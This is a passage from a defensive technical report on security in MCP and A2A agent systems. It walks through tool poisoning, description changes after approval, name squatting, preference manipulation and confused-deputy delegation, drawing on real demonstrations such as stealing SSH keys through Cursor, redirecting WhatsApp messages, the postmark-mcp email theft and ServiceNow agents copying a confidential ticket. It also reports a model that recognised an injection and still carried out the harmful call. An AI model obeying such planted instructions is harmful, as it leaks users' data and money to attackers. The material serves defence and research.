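# Controlling Unsupervised Tool Discovery and Unverified Remote Execution in Multi-Agent Systems

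## How agents find and call tools and other agents

A language model by itself produces only text. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as reading a file, sending mail, or running a command. Without tools, the model proposes steps and the user carries them out one at a time, for example by opening the calendar or creating the ticket (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). With tools, the program carries out the steps itself, and the user may see only the outcome.

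A multi-agent system divides work among several agents, which may belong to one company or to companies that have never dealt with each other. In an example from IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, a shop's inventory agent reads a stock database and finds a product running low. It notifies an order agent, which places orders with the suppliers' agents.

Two open standards define how such connections work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both. In the A2A project's comparison, a tool takes structured input and returns structured output, often in a single exchange, while an agent plans, keeps track of a task over time and may exchange several messages with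 whoever made the request. An agent that accepts a task over A2A will often call its own tools over MCP to complete it.

MCP and A2A are both widely used. When the current MCP specification came out on 28 July 2026, the maintainers' release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave a figure of over 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year, and counted more than 950 servers in the directory for Claude users. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. For A2A, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists more than 150 supporting organisations and production use in finance, supply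 chains and mobile operating systems.

### A purchasing assistant

Suppose a company has a purchasing assistant, an agent that reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices. An employee asks it to pay the invoices due this week. One email contains an invoice for 4,200 euros, but the company keeps its books in dollars. The assistant has no currency conversion tool, so it searches for one while it runs. It finds `convert_currency` on an outside firm's server, which nobody at the company has ever looked at, and starts using it.

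The assistant now has the dollar amount but cannot pay, because only the finance department's agent holds the credentials for the bank account. The assistant therefore passes the job to the finance agent, which pays the vendor from that account by calling its own tool, `pay_invoice(vendor, amount)`.

The search for the currency tool is unsupervised discovery because the agent adds a tool to the set in use at run time without a check by any person or rule. The payment becomes unverified remote execution if the finance agent acts without checking who asked, what will run or whether the company allows it. A delegation chain, the sequence from the user through each agent to the tool that finally acts, connects the employee to the bank. The function at the end of the chain receives only a vendor and an amount, without the employee's request or the mail from which the amount came.

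### One tool call, step by step

According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), an MCP connection has a host, a client and a server. The host is the application in which the model works, here the purchasing assistant. It creates a separate client for each server it uses, and each client connects to exactly one server. The server offers the tools and may run on the same machine as the host or anywhere on the internet.

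First the client asks what the server has to offer, with a request named `tools/list`. The currency server might reply with this entry:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_currency",
  "description": "Convert an amount into another currency at today's rate",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "from": { "type": "string" },
      "to": { "type": "string" }
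    },
    "required": ["amount", "from", "to"]
  }
}
```

The tool description consists of the name, the text and the schema (the list of parameters and their types). The host places it in the model's context, the text the model works from, along with the employee's request and the supplier's mail. The model then uses these descriptions to pick a tool and writes the arguments (4200, EUR, USD). The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically as it interprets the conversation.

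The model produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and the client turns that text into a `tools/call` request, so the model itself never uses the network. The server runs whatever code is behind that name and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. If a tool needs more information during a call, the server can return a question instead of a result, and the client repeats the call with the answer. A server can therefore also collect information from the user, as in the specification's example, which asks for a GitHub username.

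A server's list of tools may change at any time. Servers that support change notices should notify subscribed clients, which then fetch the list again. Tool names have to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool named `search`. The Model Context Protocol tools page recommends that clients add a server identifier to each tool name, and warns against using the name a server gives itself, because two servers may use the same one.

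Human approval is also a recommendation. In standards of this kind, MUST binds every implementation, but an implementer can set aside a SHOULD for good reason. The protocol uses SHOULD both for letting a person refuse tool calls and for showing confirmation prompts before sensitive operations, so a host that never asks the user anything can still conform.

One of MCP's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host enforces this separation. This protects data from being read by other servers, but it does much less to protect the model from text that a server supplies, because the host gathers material from all its clients into one context. For example, a currency server cannot read the user's mailbox, but its tool description and results appear alongside the mail in the context the model reads.

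### The redesign of July 2026

Until July 2026, a client opened each connection with a handshake in which it and the server exchanged their protocol versions, identities and capabilities. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client returned with every later request. This worked well for a single server that could remember its sessions, but poorly for large deployments. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on the release candidate, an operator running many copies of a server had to route each client back to the same copy and keep a store of sessions that all copies could reach.

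The new specification drops both the handshake and the session. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and should also identify the client. Any copy of the server can answer any request. A server must offer a `server/discover` call that lets clients learn its versions, capabilities and identity in advance, but clients need not use it. A client that already knows a tool's name can call that tool in its first request to the server.

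Tool lists can now be cached. Each list comes with a lifetime in milliseconds, during which the client may treat it as fresh, and a marker for whether shared intermediaries may store it. The lifetime in the specification's example is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. The list must no longer vary between connections, though it can still depend on the caller's permissions.

A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a handle, an identifier such as `basket_id` for a shopping cart, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol tools page describes such a handle as "a name, not a capability", meaning that having it should not by itself grant access. A server that authenticates its callers should therefore check on every call whether the caller may use that basket. A server without authentication cannot check this, so anyone who has the handle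 can use the basket. The guidance in that case is to make the handle hard to guess and to let it expire.

The redesign changed less about the control of agents than its size suggests. Client and server still describe themselves, now in each request instead of in a handshake, and there is still no step at which anyone approves the server. The main improvement is that each request makes sense on its own, so a checkpoint between client and server can evaluate it without reconstructing a session. Tool names even travel in web headers that such a checkpoint can read. The release also tightened the rules for obtaining credentials. Because of caching, a client may go on using a tool description for some minutes after the server has changed it. When the cached list expires, the next fetch brings in whatever the server now offers, and the tools page does not require the client to ask the user for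 fresh approval at that point.

### Handing a task to another agent

A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes it using four objects: an agent card, a task, a message and an artifact. The agent card is a machine-readable file in which an agent states its name, provider, skills, network addresses and the kind of login it expects. Agents use the other three objects to carry out work.

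To find the finance agent, the purchasing assistant needs its card. According to the A2A project's page on discovery, the assistant can fetch the card from a fixed path on the agent's web domain (`/.well-known/agent-card.json`), query a registry that collects cards, or use an address that someone configured beforehand. Only the last method requires a person to have chosen the agent in advance. A2A prescribes no standard interface for registries, so each registry's operator decides how carefully to vet its entries. A newer proposal, described in specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, would have each domain publish one catalogue of all its MCP servers and A2A agents, so that registries and other agents can find them "from one fetch".

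The next step is choosing an agent. A card lists each skill by name, tags and example requests, but the standard gives these words no fixed meaning. Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide that matching a task to an agent therefore requires either a model call or a routing table that the operator writes. With a model call, the model compares descriptions written by the parties that want the work. Ghumare likens the examples on a card to product copy. The Agentic AI Foundation lists as one of the standard's merits that agents delegate "without a human brokering the handoff".

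The assistant then sends a message, which may be a plain sentence asking the finance agent to pay the supplier the equivalent of 4,200 euros in dollars. The finance agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier. The task moves from submitted to working, may pause while the agent waits for more input or authorisation, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The assistant can check the status periodically, hold a connection open for updates, or give the finance agent a web address to send them to. The result arrives as an artifact, such as a payment confirmation.

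A2A keeps the remote agent opaque by design. The assistant gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the finance agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It cannot tell whether the finance agent called `pay_invoice` once or twice, or passed the job to a third agent. An MCP call also has a schema for its arguments, whereas an A2A message can be a sentence that the receiving model has to interpret.

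Under the A2A specification, a server must authenticate every request according to the requirements on its agent card, but a client only "should" verify the server's certificate. A valid certificate shows control of a domain name but doesn't establish that the company should trust that domain. The specification leaves each implementation to define what an authenticated caller may do.

### What each side accepts unchecked

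When Microsoft presented a toolkit for governing tool calls in April 2026, it placed the gap between the model deciding to make a call and anything confirming that the call is permitted. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no built-in point where a policy can stop the call. In the purchasing case, there are six places where one side accepts something from the other without verifying it. The right-hand column of the table is based on the MCP tools page and the A2A specification.

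| What passes | In the purchasing case | What the specifications provide |
|---|---|---|
| The description | The model takes the currency server's text as a true account of the tool | Clients must distrust optional notes on a tool's behaviour unless they trust the server; no step compares the description with the code |
| The server's identity | The assistant takes the server to belong to the firm it names | MCP servers state their own names, which need not be unique; A2A clients should verify certificates |
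| The caller's authority | The finance agent takes the assistant's request as the company's wish | MCP servers must have access controls; A2A servers must authenticate callers but set their own rules on permission |
| The arguments | `pay_invoice` receives a vendor and an amount that a model wrote | MCP servers must validate inputs; clients should show them to the user first |
| The code that runs | The outside firm's server runs whatever its operator installed | Neither protocol gives the caller a view of the code |
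| The result | The converted figure enters the context and becomes the amount to pay | MCP clients should validate results before the model reads them |

"Unchecked" here means that the protocol does not force an effective check, though a host or server can add one for every row. There is a reasonable case for leaving the checks to them, because no protocol can specify which vendors a company pays, and MCP's designers wanted servers to be extremely easy to build, with the host handling policy and consent. The drawback is that a deployment without the checks works just as smoothly as one with them, and the two may look alike to the user.

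Several of the entries are requirements on the server, and the client cannot observe whether the server meets them. These rules help an honest server but do not protect the client from a hostile one.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares four agent protocols and singles out MCP's lack of a mandatory check that binds an executable tool to its provider. It makes this claim testable by measuring how often a call reaches the wrong provider when a host connects to several servers at once. This can happen without a break-in if two tools have the same name and the rule for choosing between them is careless.

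### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Many attacks on agents are possible because language models receive the operator's instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions, mail and the results of earlier calls as text in one context. Developers mark the source of each part and train models to give some parts more weight, but no mechanism makes a model treat one passage as a command and another as data. LevelBlue, a security firm, says the root of the problem is that models can't easily separate trusted from untrusted input. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by using text in the data a model reads to affect it as an instruction would.

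The text could reach the purchasing assistant through a supplier's email, the currency tool's description, the finance agent's card or a conversion result. A conventional program that reads a sentence in an invoice just stores or prints it, but an agent may act on it. Because one call's output feeds the next call's arguments, the effect can appear several steps later.

Instructing the model to ignore such text does not reliably protect an agent. Microsoft tested how well written rules alone constrain an agent, using 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial. It reports a violation rate of 26.67%, which would fit 12 successful attacks out of the 45. The exact rate will differ between models and deserves little weight, because the test was small and Microsoft was offering an alternative to written rules. The result does support Microsoft's narrower conclusion that instruction-following is not a security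 boundary. Even a failure rate of a few per cent would leave a bank account poorly protected, since an attacker can keep sending mail.

Prompt injection explains how an outsider can change what an agent tries to do. To explain why the attempt succeeds, security engineers use an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose an email leads the assistant to request payment to a vendor the company has never dealt with. The sender has no authority over the company's money, but the assistant is allowed to ask the finance agent for payments, and the finance agent is allowed to make them. The finance agent correctly verifies that the request comes from the assistant, and the bank correctly verifies that the order comes from the finance agent. The payment goes through because neither check establishes on whose behalf the caller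 is acting.

Either problem can occur without the other. A shopping server that accepts a `basket_id` from anyone who presents it is a confused deputy, even if no model has misread anything. An agent with no tools can follow an injected instruction, but the harm is limited to the text it produces. The purchasing assistant is exposed to both problems because it reads mail from strangers and the finance agent acts on what it says.

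## How a false or altered tool gets chosen

The purchasing assistant picked `convert_currency` because its name and one-line description matched the job. Whoever runs the server wrote both and can rewrite them before the client's next fetch. An attacker who wants an agent to use a bad tool, or to misuse a good one, therefore often doesn't need to break into anything and may only need to offer a tool with the right wording.

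Researchers use a confusing number of names for these attacks. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) distinguishes 25 classes of attack. The five failures below cover most of what can go wrong in discovery, and a single malicious server can combine several of them.

| Failure | What the attacker controls | What the agent sees | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
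| Tool poisoning | The description of the attacker's own tool | Documentation with instructions mixed in | Nobody compares the text with what the tool does |
| Interference with another tool | The same description, but with text about someone else's tool | A rule for using a trusted tool | Nothing confines a description to its own tool |
| Squatting or name collision | The name of a tool or package | A familiar name | Nothing ties the name to its rightful publisher |
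| Silent tool change | A later version of the description or the code | The new version, with no sign that it is new | Nobody compares it with the version the user approved |
| Choice manipulation | The wording of an ordinary-looking description | The most attractive of several similar tools | The model has no independent evidence of quality |

### Instructions inside a description

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025), in which the security firm Invariant Labs described an attack on Cursor, a programming assistant. The firm set up a server with a single tool that added two numbers and also accepted a text field for a side note. The tool's description explained the addition but also included instructions for the model to read two files on the user's machine and put their contents in the side note. One file held credentials for other MCP servers, and the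 other held the user's private key for logging in to remote computers. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a short name for the tool and left out part of the arguments even when expanded. The user therefore could not see that the call would send the key off the machine.

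Commands are hard to distinguish from documentation in a tool description, because the description exists to tell the model how to use the tool. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for suspicious wording, which rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios but also flagged nine of 125 genuine descriptions. Six of those nine only advised the model to use a neighbouring tool instead. The attacks that the scanner missed phrased the instruction as a policy, wrote it in another language, or placed it outside the description, such as in a tool's result.

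### A rule about someone else's tool

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and the attacker's server again offered an addition tool. This time the addition tool's description contained an instruction for the model to send every email to the attacker's address. When a user asked Cursor to email a particular person, the agent sent the email to the attacker without ever calling the addition tool.

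All the tool descriptions share one context, and the protocol doesn't limit a currency server's text to currency. In the purchasing case, the description of `convert_currency` could specify which account number to use for a certain vendor. The finance agent would then receive a well-formed request from the agent that usually sends them, and a log of calls would show only tools that the company trusts.

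### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week later, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), from the same firm, Invariant Labs, described an attack that also involves a change after installation. The agent is connected to whatsapp-mcp, a server that lets it read and send the user's messages, and to an attacker's server that offers a random fact of the day.

The fact tool has an accurate description at installation, and the user approves it. The attacker's server changes that description the second time it launches. The new description contains instructions for the model to replace the recipient of any outgoing WhatsApp message with the attacker's number and attach the result of the last chat listing.

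The user later asks the agent to send a message. If the agent has already listed the user's chats, their contents are in its context. The agent calls the trusted `send_message` tool with the attacker's number and adds the chat history to the text. Cursor asks for confirmation and shows the correct tool, a bare phone number and the word "Hi". A long run of spaces pushes the rest of the message out of view to the right, and the dialog hides its scrollbar. A user who knows contacts by name has little reason to object.

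The attack did not require anyone to approve the malicious tool. The user had approved the harmless version, and clients did not notify users when a description changed. The user also received no later request to approve a call to the fact tool, because the agent never called it. A description takes effect as soon as the host loads it into the model's context, whether or not the agent calls the tool. Afterwards, the user approved only a WhatsApp message, which the user did want to send.

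WhatsApp's encryption offered no protection because the agent was working from the user's own account. Isolating the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have helped either, because the server only returned text.

Invariant, which sells protection for agents, showed that the attack worked on a popular client in April 2025. It reported no success rate over repeated runs, so the demonstration does not show how reliably the attack works.

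Two days later Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needs no malicious server. The attacker sends the victim a WhatsApp message, which the agent reads while listing chats, and the agent then leaks the victim's contacts. This version took more effort because the earlier wording failed until the firm disguised the message as the end of a record in the chat listing. Invariant suggests that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, which would make a place in the tool list valuable to an attacker.

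### Why a changed description goes unnoticed

More than a year after the demonstration, Shaikh and Montaruli examined the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. They found that none of them compares a newly fetched description with the previous one. All eleven pass the text to the model as it arrives.

The two researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of an MCP development kit, who rejected the report on the grounds that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". They are right about notifications, since a hostile server won't announce its own change. But a client can store a fingerprint of the approved text and compare it at the next fetch without the server's cooperation. Reviewing calls is a weak substitute for this check, because in the WhatsApp case the call under review named the right tool.

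The other vendors gave similar answers. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on exactly what the server provides and "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft said that AutoGen's documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet a server as they would any outside service. This is a normal position for a software library, but it depends on someone vetting the server, and nobody does when discovery is unsupervised.

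### Two tools under one name

In tool squatting, the attacker registers a tool or package under a name that the agent, or the developer who configures it, already associates with someone else. The attack needs no hidden instruction, and MCP makes it easier because names have to be unique only within one server. Sources use the term "shadowing" differently. Invariant uses it for a description that interferes with another tool, while *MCPGuard* (2025), a study of vulnerabilities in MCP servers, uses it for weaknesses in how MCP manages names and context.

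In 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios, the malicious server offered a tool with the same name as a legitimate one. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name, so 250 attack runs ended before the model had read anything. The adapters of five other frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, either failed or dropped one of the two definitions. To keep the experiment going, the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition. Their results for those five frameworks therefore show what happens after a malicious definition replaces a legitimate one, but not how often an attacker would achieve that.

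Refusing duplicate names blocks only exact matches. A tool named `send_mail` can still appear alongside one named `send_email`, and the model then has to choose between them by their descriptions.

### Descriptions written to be preferred

Suppose five servers offer currency conversion and all five work. The model has to choose from what each provider has written, because it has no reviews, prices or track record. *ToolTweak* (2025) presents an automatic method that repeatedly rewrites a tool's name and description, keeping the changes that raise its selection rate. The rate rose from around 20%, which would be an even share among five tools, to as high as 81%. Wording that worked on one model tended to work on others, both open and closed, so an attacker can refine it on a model they run themselves.

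*MPMA* (2025) describes one wording strategy in which the provider claims to offer the best tool in the world, and another that borrows from advertising by calling the tool reliable and precise. The advertising version is harder to spot because honest providers write the same way.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Les Dissonances*, gave an agent a standard Google search tool and a rival whose description mentioned "low-latency responses". The agent's model, Qwen2.5, chose the rival for all 30 test queries. They then automated the process. One model chose between pairs of tools, a second rewrote the winning descriptions to stress a quality such as efficiency, and the rewritten versions competed again. Llama 3.1 was the least affected, but largely because it tended to take whichever tool came first in the list. Two existing search tools also competed well against the rewritten rivals, apparently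 because their descriptions already made similar claims.

The harm so far is unfair competition, but it becomes a security problem when the preferred tool also does something its description omits. In the *ToolTweak* experiments, paraphrasing all descriptions before the model read them and filtering out unnatural text each spread the model's choices more evenly across tools, but neither method identifies which providers are honest.

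### Helpers that insert themselves into a task

A malicious tool can also offer to assist a popular tool instead of competing with it. Once the malicious tool is in the sequence of calls, it collects data from the tools around it or alters what passes between them. Li and colleagues call this cross-tool harvesting and polluting.

One of their examples uses a financial news tool that accepts only stock ticker symbols. The researchers added a helper whose stated purpose was to convert company names into tickers. GPT-4o could supply the tickers itself, but it called the helper anyway. In one test run, the helper changed Netflix to Nike. The stated purposes of other helpers included checking the format of an input, explaining an error message and screening the user's prompt for attacks. In the purchasing case, a supposed validator of bank details would receive those of every vendor the company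 pays and could return a different account number.

These helpers may work as described, and nothing in their output looks like an instruction. A helper can collect extra data just by defining a parameter for it, such as the user's current address "for validation".

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 66 tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex repositories, chosen partly because they were free to set up. Their program, Chord, used GPT-4o to write a matching helper for each tool and to run the agent. Chord made five attempts with the helper placed before the target tool and five with it placed after. A helper entered the agent's tool sequence for 50 of the 66 tools, collected data in 48 cases and altered information in 45.

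Those counts, roughly 68 to 76%, treat a tool as "vulnerable" after a single success in five attempts, so they are less alarming than they sound. The average rates for a sample of ten susceptible tools are more informative. Helpers placed before the target got in 78% of the time, collected the intended data in 49% of attempts and altered the outcome in 18%. For helpers placed after the target, the figures were 73%, 46% and 41%. Four existing defences did not reduce these rates consistently. The most useful was a filter that removes tools unnecessary for the task, but it sometimes removed the legitimate tool too.

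None of this can happen unless the helper is already among the agent's tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, describes one way it can get there. LangChain's documentation recommends importing tools in bundles, and a malicious tool can go unnoticed among useful ones.

### How often models follow a poisoned description

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. The researchers took 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and added a poisoned tool to each server's list. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497. Each case pairs a harmless request with a poisoned description, and the harmful act always requires a legitimate tool already on the server. The researchers recorded which call the model proposed but did not execute it.

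Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. They succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%), DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (70.2%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the poisoned text in 34.3% of cases. It had the highest refusal rate of any model, but that rate was below 3%. Attacks usually failed because the model overlooked the instruction, not because it recognised the attack.

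Attacks that changed one parameter of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, 46.7% of the time. Tool descriptions that added an unrelated harmful step to an ordinary action, such as creating a file, succeeded 26.7% of the time. An invoice agent is exposed to the first kind, because an attacker can change the payee and leave the rest of the call as the user intended.

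Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more susceptible because they follow instructions better. Their data support this for reasoning, where a model works through a problem before it answers. Switching reasoning on raised the rate for Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%, and the other Qwen3 sizes showed the same pattern. The effect of model size is less clear, because with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a lower rate than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion a lower rate than the 32-billion.

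The researchers also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions, where their success rate fell to nearly zero. The model reads a tool result just before deciding what to do next, but it reads a description long before the instruction is relevant. Effective poisoned descriptions therefore state when the instruction applies and give a plausible reason for it.

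### Do newer models do better?

Shaikh and Montaruli ran their experiment in July 2026 and, unlike Wang and colleagues, let the tool calls run. They tested 12 set-ups (11 frameworks and the plain OpenAI interface) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs. In each run, the agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate server logged anything that reached the simulated attacker.

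Of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks. In 742 of these, a request reached the logging server, and 255 of those requests carried the secret, so theft was confirmed in about 2.8% of valid runs. This is a low estimate because in another 1,067 runs the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself. The test version of that tool sent nothing onward, but a real attacker would receive whatever the call contained.

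The model mattered far more than the framework. Nine of the 12 set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. AG2 had only 4.6%, but this was because its machinery rarely completed the outgoing call, and the model had still tried to make it. The models ranged much more widely:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
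| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models do much better than its older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description, so at least part of its resistance comes from recognising the attack. But Mistral's newer Large 3 failed at twice the rate of Large 2, so a newer model isn't always safer.

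In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

The lowest figures should be read with some caution. Shaikh and Montaruli drew their scenarios largely from published techniques, which may have been in the newest models' training data, and they did not adapt the attacks to each model. Claude Fable 5's provider also blocked some requests before the model produced any output, and the researchers excluded these runs. Counting them all as successful attacks would raise the model's rate to 13.5%, though that is surely too harsh.

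DeepSeek-R1's results are the clearest reason not to compare attack success rates across studies. Its rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The two experiments used different attacks, different scoring and different software around the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure whether each model could complete the harmless task, so a model that rarely manages to call a tool would look resistant. It is unknown whether this explains DeepSeek-R1's low rate in their study.

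Success rates also vary widely with the wording of the attack. A description that put its instruction in Chinese or German and presented it as a compliance step succeeded 66.0% of the time, while invisible characters never worked in 209 attempts. In the "dynamic registration" scenario, which had a 3.8% rate, the description only mentioned a mechanism for adding or altering tools at run time. No tool was added during the run, so the figure doesn't measure how often attacks using that mechanism succeed.

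### When every tool is genuine

Keeping false tools out would not stop every attack of this type. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that use only legitimate tools. The attacker controls only a web page, post or email that one of the tools reads. The attacker's text leads the agent to fetch private data with a second tool and send it out with a third. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes the same pattern, in which each tool may comply with security policy on its own.

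Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers and confirmed, by running them, that 1,062 tools (8.7%) could perform at least one of the three steps. These tools were on 370 servers, 27.2% of the total. People install tools to do ordinary things like read files and send email, so these capabilities don't make a server malicious. But an attacker can exploit them through a poisoned tool description or web page.

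The researchers built ten chains of three tools and tried each ten times in Cursor, with automatic execution on so that no person reviewed the calls. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Chains of related tools worked better, while one that had to send private data out through the name of a music collection never succeeded.

In a further test with a single chain, three attack wordings and five client programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 53 of 75. The perfect scores on this narrow test are weak evidence of general resistance, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 later failed 14.5% of the time against Shaikh and Montaruli's wider set of attacks.

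### A malicious package in use

All of these figures come from experiments in which researchers attacked their own agents. The postmark-mcp package is a confirmed case outside the laboratory. Postmark sends email on behalf of applications. Someone copied the code of a genuine MCP server for Postmark from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm.

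Fifteen versions of the postmark-mcp package worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives that version's release date as 17 September 2025. Koi Security, the firm that discovered the added line, stresses that nothing else changed. The package's entry in OSV's public record of malicious packages, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also dates the malicious behaviour from that version.

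The case combines squatting with a silent change to the tool's code, so a client that compared tool descriptions would have found no difference. The model received no poisoned text and called the email tool as the user wanted, so even the most resistant model in Shaikh and Montaruli's table would have sent the same emails.

The extent of the damage is uncertain. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reported 1,500 downloads a week, and ThaiCERT counted 1,643 before the package disappeared from npm, though downloads do not correspond exactly to users. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* cites Koi's estimate that the package may have exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails, and adds that the true number is unknown and may be lower. Emails that passed through such a server could include password reset links and invoices.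 Deleting the package from npm stopped new installations, but existing copies would keep forwarding mail until someone removed them.

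## How one agent is led to recruit another

In the attacks described so far, an agent called the wrong tool or gave the right tool the wrong arguments. An agent can also discover other agents, which may have tools and permissions it lacks. An attacker who influences the purchasing assistant can therefore try to use the tools and permissions of every agent the assistant can find, including the finance agent's access to the bank account.

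Replies between agents give an attacker a second way to make one agent recruit another. An agent that takes on a task often replies with advice about the next step, such as using a different program for a file or sending the request to another agent. The calling agent has to act on such advice, or the system could not recover from ordinary problems. An attacker can exploit this without controlling any of the agents, by placing text where one of them will read it.

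### The ServiceNow ticket

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Agents in its AI product, Now Assist, can call on each other even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni described how a user with very few permissions could exploit this feature to read a confidential ticket.

Three defaults let agents find each other. First, customers could choose between ServiceNow's own language model and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported agent discovery. Second, agents can invoke each other only if they are on the same team, and Now Assist automatically grouped all agents deployed to the same chat channel into one team, often without users realising it. Third, every agent was marked "discoverable" when it was published.

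Two background components use these settings. The first manages the flow of information and delegates work. When it needs an agent for a task, the second, called the Orchestrator, searches the team's discoverable agents for the one most suitable for the task. This search does not establish whether the user wanted the task done.

AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, deployed two of ServiceNow's standard agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads incident tickets and summarises them. The other can read, create and update records in many of the platform's tables. Costello also created a user who could open tickets but not read those of other people. The attack then ran as follows:

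1. The low-privileged user opened a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to process the new ticket.
3. The agent took the description as part of its task, and the search for help led to the record management agent.
4. The record management agent read the confidential ticket and copied its text into the user's ticket.
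5. The user opened their own ticket and read the text.

The platform's access rules did not stop the copying, because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of the person who started the interaction. The administrator was entitled to read both tickets, and no check considered that the user who wrote the instruction was not. This is the confused deputy problem again, with a second agent supplying the ability the first one lacked.

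ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used more complex prompts to make agents give a user the administrator role and email out the contents of records. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors such agents, published no success rate, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

### ServiceNow's reply and the settings that limit the attack

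ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello agrees, and told The Hacker News that the cause "isn't a bug in the AI" but a set of default options. ServiceNow's reply describes the software fairly, but it leaves customers to correct defaults that many do not know about. According to AppOmni, even most platform administrators are unaware of the two components that carry out discovery.

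AppOmni recommends the following settings:

- **Supervised execution.** A person reviews each action of any tool that can change records or send email. The attack works only if the tools run without supervision.
- **The override property.** If an administrator sets `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` to true, an agent with one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. The default is false, and customers should keep it that way.
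- **Separate teams.** Each team contains only the agents needed for one kind of task, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot find one that edits records.

Putting agents on separate teams limits the damage from an injection but does not prevent it, since an attacker can still misuse whatever the agents on the same team can do. Supervision works only if the administrator notices that copying text between tickets has nothing to do with summarising one.

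### Finding an agent's colleagues from a chat window

An attacker who can talk to a multi-agent system directly does not need to plant a ticket. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of such an attack on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. The researchers acted as an ordinary user of the chatbot in Amazon's sample energy management application, where a supervisor agent delegates work to three others.

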